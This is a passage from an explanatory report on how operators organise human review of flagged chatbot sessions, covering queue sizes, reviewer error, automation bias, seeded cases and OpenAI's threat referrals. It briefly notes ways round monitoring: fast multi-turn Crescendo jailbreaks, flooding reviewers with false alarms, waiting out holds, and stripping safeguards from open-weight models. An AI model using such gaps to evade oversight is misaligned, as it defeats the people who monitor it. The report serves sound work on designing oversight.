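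Companies have interpreted the law's scope differently. OpenAI's report for 2025 includes ChatGPT's chat interface, search and GPTs, and states that users can challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law, without listing them. Users may therefore have a formal complaints route on one chatbot but not on another.

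Even where Article 20 applies, a person may not have to read every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that Article 20's wording requires decisions "under the supervision" of qualified staff, which seems to let software handle individual cases while people oversee the process at a higher level.

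## Organising human review

A monitor can check every turn of every session, but people can read only a small fraction. Operators therefore use software to choose which sessions people read, but leave serious decisions about users to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this arrangement for ChatGPT. Automated tools scan what users write and do, and trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context. A reviewer can find a violation, conclude that the user may commit violence, pass the case on for a closer look, or dismiss it.

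The order of the queue matters when there are more flags than staff can read. The session score alone is a poor guide because it ignores how much harm is at stake. A better ranking multiplies the probability that the user is hostile by the harm a reviewer could still prevent. With invented figures, a session with a 5% probability and 100 units of preventable harm comes to 5, so it goes ahead of one with a 50% probability and 4 units, which comes to 2. A session in which the agent has already sent out the stolen data can wait, unless the same user has another session open.

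### The size of the queue

On the hypothetical service used to set the alarm threshold, the three-warning rule raises 2,098 flags a day, of which 100 are true. At five minutes per flag, reviewers need 175 hours, or 22 eight-hour shifts, to read them all. The example then assumes a second automated check that removes 90% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. The last three rows of the table assume that reviewers confirm 80% of the true flags they read and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones.

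| | All flags | After the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags a day | 2,098 | 290 |
| Attackers among them | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary users among them | 1,998 | 200 |
| Eight-hour shifts | 22 | 3 |
| Attackers confirmed | 80 | 72 |
| Ordinary users wrongly confirmed | 100 | 10 |
| Share of confirmed users who are innocent | 56% | 12% |

The second check saves 19 reviewer shifts a day but misses ten attackers. To find them, reviewers would have to read the 1,808 flags it removed, which would take about 15 hours per attacker. A bakery would not pay for that work, but the operator of a general assistant might, though only for the kinds of request where one missed attack could be disastrous.

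A better detector can shorten the review queue without missing more cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that scores each image to guide human reviewers. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026). Each flag was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which matches the reported doubling. The article doesn't give the number of images, and abusive images are probably easier to recognise than hostile conversations.

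Three shifts would be too few in practice. The 290 flags take 24.2 hours to read, so three reviewers would fall slightly behind even on an average day, and flags don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable reading times,

average time from flag to verdict = average reading time / (1 − load)

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up. With a reading time of five minutes, a flag gets its verdict after 25 minutes on average at 80% load and after 100 minutes at 95%. Several reviewers who share a queue do better than this, but their delays also grow steeply as they approach full load.

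### Why review does not cancel the base-rate problem

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so the calculation for an alarm applies to their verdicts too. With the error rates above, a reviewer's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. It raises the probability that a flagged user is hostile from about 5% to 44% in the first queue, and from 31% to 88% in the second.

The reviewers are equally careful in both queues, but the second queue gives better results because fewer innocent people reach it. An operator who wants more reliable verdicts may therefore gain more from improving the detector than from retraining the reviewers.

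Another option is to have a second person reread every confirmed session. For the first queue, rereading 180 sessions would take 15 hours a day. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, both would confirm 64 attackers and 5 ordinary users, so only 7% of the users confirmed twice would be innocent.

However, reviewers who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 100 wrong confirmations come from sessions that would mislead anyone, such as a security student's homework. The second reading would then leave about 51 innocent users and 64 attackers, so 44% of the users confirmed would be innocent. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they get new information, such as the user's answer when asked what they were doing.

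### What a reviewer should see

The reviewer needs the whole session, including the system's replies, because a user's message can look sinister alone but reasonable as an answer to something the system just suggested. In a Brazilian criminal case that began with a report from OpenAI, the defence lawyer argues that the company gave investigators the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

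The reviewer also needs the warning log to see which rule fired and why. If a broken booking tool caused the warnings, the reviewer can dismiss the flag in seconds and report the fault.

It also helps if the review form has fields for the most plausible innocent explanation and for anything in the session that contradicts it. In the repair-firm example, the user who asked for customers' phone numbers and for an email to be sent to an outside address could be a new employee working from a private account, which the reviewer can check with the firm. Without these fields, the reviewer might never consider that explanation, because the session was already labelled suspicious when they received it.

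Some threats take shape over days, so reviewing one session may not be enough. OpenAI's reviewers also look at patterns of behaviour over time, which means a stranger reads more of someone's private writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about people who read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and reports that the chats can include sensitive personal information. That project is separate from safety review, but safety reviewers are likely to see equally personal material. OpenAI says it limits these reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. An operator can go further by hiding names and contact details, and by opening older sessions only if the flagged one gives a specific reason to.

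### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

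A reviewer who sees a flag such as "session score 0.93" before the transcript already has a reason to find an attack. The operator can show the transcript first, record the reviewer's provisional verdict, and only then reveal the score and the rule that triggered the flag. Comparing the verdicts from before and after shows how often this information changes reviewers' minds and whether those changes are improvements.

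Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because people who see many false or repeated alarms start to dismiss them, including the true ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. With each additional reminder during a patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

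Reviewers may miss attackers because they are rare, even when the reviewers aren't tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. About one in 21 flags in the first invented queue involves an attacker, compared with about one in three in the second.

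These experiments involved X-rays, medical reminders and pictures of objects, so their error rates don't apply to people reading chats. But if the effects are at all similar, they strengthen the case for the second check. Suppose reviewers of the long queue are so used to false flags that they confirm only 60% of the true ones instead of 80%. They would confirm 60 attackers a day, while reviewers of the short queue would confirm 72, even though the second check had already missed ten.

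Operators can reduce reviewer fatigue by grouping flags that share a cause. If a software update makes a booking tool fail, one reviewer can look at a few of the resulting flags and dismiss the rest together. Reviewers should also be free to answer "unsure", because someone forced to choose between two verdicts under time pressure will often choose the one that takes less work to justify.

### Measuring disagreement and error

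An operator can check how consistent the reviewers are by sending some sessions to two people without telling either. The raw share of matching verdicts can be misleading, because reviewers who dismiss most flags will often agree by chance. In the first queue, reviewers confirm 8.6% of flags. Two people who each confirmed 8.6% at random would still agree 84% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

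κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 sessions from the short queue. They both confirm 20 and both dismiss 65, so they agree on 85%. Of the other 15, the first reviewer confirms eight and the second confirms seven, which brings their totals to 28 and 27. Chance agreement is therefore 0.28 × 0.27 + 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.601, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) = 0.62.

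The operator should then calculate kappa separately for each rule and each kind of request. If reviewers agree about requests for other people's data but not about role play, the written policy on role play is probably unclear, and more training on the same policy won't help much.

Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, since they may share a misconception. To measure their accuracy, the operator can seed the queue with sessions whose correct verdict is already known. These should include both attacks and harmless sessions that look hostile, and reviewers should not be able to tell them from the rest of the queue. The attacks can come from red-team exercises, and the harmless cases from sessions whose users later proved that they had permission.

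A small number of seeded cases a day is enough if the operator is patient. With 15 a day, half of them attacks, reviewers will have judged 200 known attacks after about four weeks. If they confirmed 80%, the true rate is probably between 74% and 86%. Figures for a single reviewer would be much less certain, so disciplining someone over a few missed cases would be unfair.

### Sampling sessions that no rule flagged

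A team that reads only flagged sessions never sees what its detector misses. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations with ChatGPT had become. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Regularly reading a random sample of conversations, without a list of expected problems, might have revealed the pattern sooner.

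Random samples are inefficient for finding rare attackers, though. The invented rule catches all 100 attackers, which is optimistic. If another 40 went unflagged each day among about 97,900 sessions, a reviewer who read 100 unflagged sessions a day would find one about every 24 days. Sampling heavily where attackers are more likely is more productive. The 1,808 flags that the second check removed include ten attackers, so a reviewer who read 100 of these a day would find one about every two days. Each attacker found this way counts as about 18 when estimating the group's total, because the reviewer reads one session in 18.

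Reviewer error matters even more here than in the main queue. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of harmless sessions as attacks, they will find about five "attackers" in every 100 unflagged sessions, nearly all of them innocent. Extrapolating to the whole service would give an estimate of almost 4,900 missed attackers a day when there are 40. An operator should therefore have several people examine each apparent attack before using it in an estimate, and should not restrict anyone's account because of it.

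Sampling also means that reviewers read the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion. The operator should tell users this, keep the sample small and delete the copies once reviewers have recorded their verdicts.

These checks increase the daily queue to 434 sessions (290 flags, 29 second readings, 15 seeded cases and 100 unflagged sessions), which take 36 hours to review. Five reviewers would be busy 90% of the time, and six would have some spare capacity for busier days.

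### Returning verdicts to the detector

When a reviewer's verdict will be used as a label for the detector, the reviewer should specify whether it refers to intent, an attempt or a success. A separate field should record what action the operator took, because a reviewer may believe that a user attempted an attack and still recommend no action.

Some verdicts are wrong, and how many depends on the queue. In the short queue, 10 of the 82 confirmed users are innocent, and 18 of the 208 dismissed users are attackers. A detector can probably learn from labels of that quality. In the long queue, 100 of the 180 confirmed users are innocent, so most of a detector's examples of attackers would be ordinary people whom both the rule and a reviewer had misjudged.

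Flagged sessions are also a biased selection. They contain only attacks that resemble those the monitor already knows, and about 28% of the short queue would be labelled "attacker", although the true share on the service is 0.10%. The operator can partly correct for this by adding the sampled sessions and weighting each session by the number it represents. If the operator sampled 100 of 97,900 unflagged sessions, each would count 979 times, while a flagged session would count once. Weights that large make the results unstable, which is a reason to sample the borderline sessions more heavily.

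If reviewers see the detector's score before they decide, their verdicts lean towards it. When the detector is then trained on those verdicts, its apparent accuracy improves although neither it nor the reviewers have become better at recognising attacks. Provisional verdicts recorded before reviewers see the score are safer labels. The operator should also set aside some independently reviewed sessions that the detector never trains on, and test each new version on them before release.

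### Cases too fast for review

Reviewers can't stop a fast attack. The successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar measured took 3.3 turns on average. At an assumed 30 seconds per turn, an attack of that length ends in under two minutes, before a reviewer could finish reading the session. If the last step would cause serious harm, the operator needs to hold it automatically until a person releases it.

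The hold should cover only the dangerous action, not the rest of the account. If the repair firm's assistant receives a request to email customer data to an outside address, it can queue that email for review and keep answering questions. An innocent user then loses some time on one email.

The operator also has to decide what happens if no reviewer is available before the hold expires. If the email goes out automatically, an attacker can wait, or keep the reviewers busy with false alarms from other accounts. If it never goes out, the operator has imposed a permanent restriction without review. The default should depend on whether the action is reversible. The system can let a booking go through, because the firm can cancel it later, but it should cancel an email containing other people's data and tell the user why.

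In October 2026, OpenAI announced two automatic responses of this kind, though for a different danger. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user appears to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't define the warning signs or give the number of chats ended. Nobody outside the company can tell yet how often these measures will affect novelists or frightened people.

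OpenAI suspends accounts for 24 hours when users try to generate sexual material involving children. The Indian Express describes this suspension as a warning, so it is a short penalty rather than a hold for review. Penalties like this and holds both end without action by the user, but only a hold commits the operator to having someone look at the case.

Warnings to other people can also come too late. OpenAI may notify parents if its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, found that these alerts often arrived late or not at all in conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA. CNA doesn't say whether the detector or the review caused the delays.

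### OpenAI's handling of threats of violence

The best-documented public cases of flagging and review involve ChatGPT users who wrote about violence. Unlike most users in this report, they threatened other people rather than attacking the model. These cases show how a company decides what to do after a flag, but not how well a monitor detects jailbreaks.

If a reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI passes the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies law enforcement if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

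In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had repeatedly asked about gun violence. Some employees thought the messages might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In February 2026, the same person allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that the company's post on community safety, published days after the apology, did not mention the shooting.

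OpenAI has defended the original decision as consistent with its rules at the time. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, who leads the company's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for a referral. He said the process had improved since, and the company has said it would refer the same account today.

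OpenAI closed the account about eight months before the shooting, after software had flagged it and people had read the messages, so slow review does not explain the failure to report. The disagreement was over the threshold for telling the police. A ban does little to protect a potential victim, and it stops the operator from seeing what the user is planning. A company that bans someone for threatening others therefore has to decide separately whether to warn anyone.

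Several lawsuits make claims beyond these agreed facts. Victims' families have filed seven, alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia sued in September 2026, claiming that the attacker planned the massacre with ChatGPT and that OpenAI detected violent exchanges without alerting the police. Eight US states sued the following month over alleged harm to users, particularly teenagers, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. These are all allegations, not court findings.

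Another lawsuit alleges that OpenAI suspended a user's account and then restored it after a review. If the allegation is true and the user was dangerous, a reviewer overruled a correct flag. Seeded cases can measure how often reviewers make this kind of mistake.

Two other cases in Mint's account show how hard it is to decide which users to report. OpenAI contacted law enforcement about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing one and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texan since then. That doesn't prove OpenAI was right not to report him, because a user with a 10% chance of attacking would also probably do nothing. For the same reason, one attack can't show how often similar users become violent.

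### The rise in police referrals

OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to the investigation that Mint summarises. The company says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

The two counts come from different sources, and neither source defines a referral precisely. Part of the increase may reflect more users or better detection. OpenAI has also become more willing to report. In an older policy quoted by Techdirt, it said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In the April 2026 post, OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when the risk is imminent and credible.

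OpenAI claims that the referrals are disrupting violent plots. But, as Rijo points out, it doesn't say how many led to an arrest or a charge, how many concerned a specific victim, or which countries received them. Nobody can calculate the precision of the referrals without knowing their outcomes, or a false-positive rate without knowing how many conversations were checked.

For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Much of that detection can rely on matching images against known material, while reviewers need far more judgement to assess written threats.

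In one case, OpenAI's systems flagged a 25-year-old man's messages about abducting, raping and killing his former girlfriend. After an employee reviewed them, the company informed the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which cites the German newspaper Bild.

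The Brazilian case is unresolved. A 36-year-old farmer is accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. If the lawyer is right, a mistaken referral led to the detention of an innocent person.

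### Privacy and public safety

The public-safety argument rests on the size of the possible harm. Eight deaths are far worse than an unnecessary police visit, and the police may know things that a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has made threats before. So a referral can be worthwhile even if most people referred would never have acted. The Southport inquiry also received a list of more than 30 cases, with over 70 deaths, in which attackers allegedly used AI systems. Fishman replied that the number involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because it is the most widely used chatbot. That is a fair point about comparing products, since a raw count doesn't measure how dangerous each one is, but it doesn't make the cases less serious.

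The argument for privacy starts with the number of innocent people involved. OpenAI's legal team wanted more privacy for users than its investigators did, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Techdirt argues that holding AI companies liable for what users do leads to more surveillance and reporting of everyone. People who expect a chatbot to report them, including those who would have accepted its advice to seek help, may also stop telling it about violent thoughts. Nobody knows how often this happens.

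Much of the privacy argument's strength comes from the base rate. Suppose that 1,000 users write messages as alarming as those from the Tumbler Ridge account, and that one of them will attack someone. These figures are invented, and the true proportion could be much higher or lower. Reporting all 1,000 would give the police a chance to stop the attack, but it would also send them to 999 people who would have harmed nobody. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police then do. A conversation at the door harms an innocent person far less than 54 days in custody, and the company cannot control which one follows.

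Referrals can only cover people who use a monitored service. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the inquiry that anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and question it repeatedly. According to Head Topics, he sees this as a significant obstacle to prevention. If the large companies report more users, some dangerous users could move to such models. Others, like the man in the Florida case, will probably keep writing their plans into whichever chatbot they already use.

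OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. To judge whether the new threshold is better than the old one, outsiders would need to know at least how many flagged cases reviewers considered, how many they referred, and what the police found in each.
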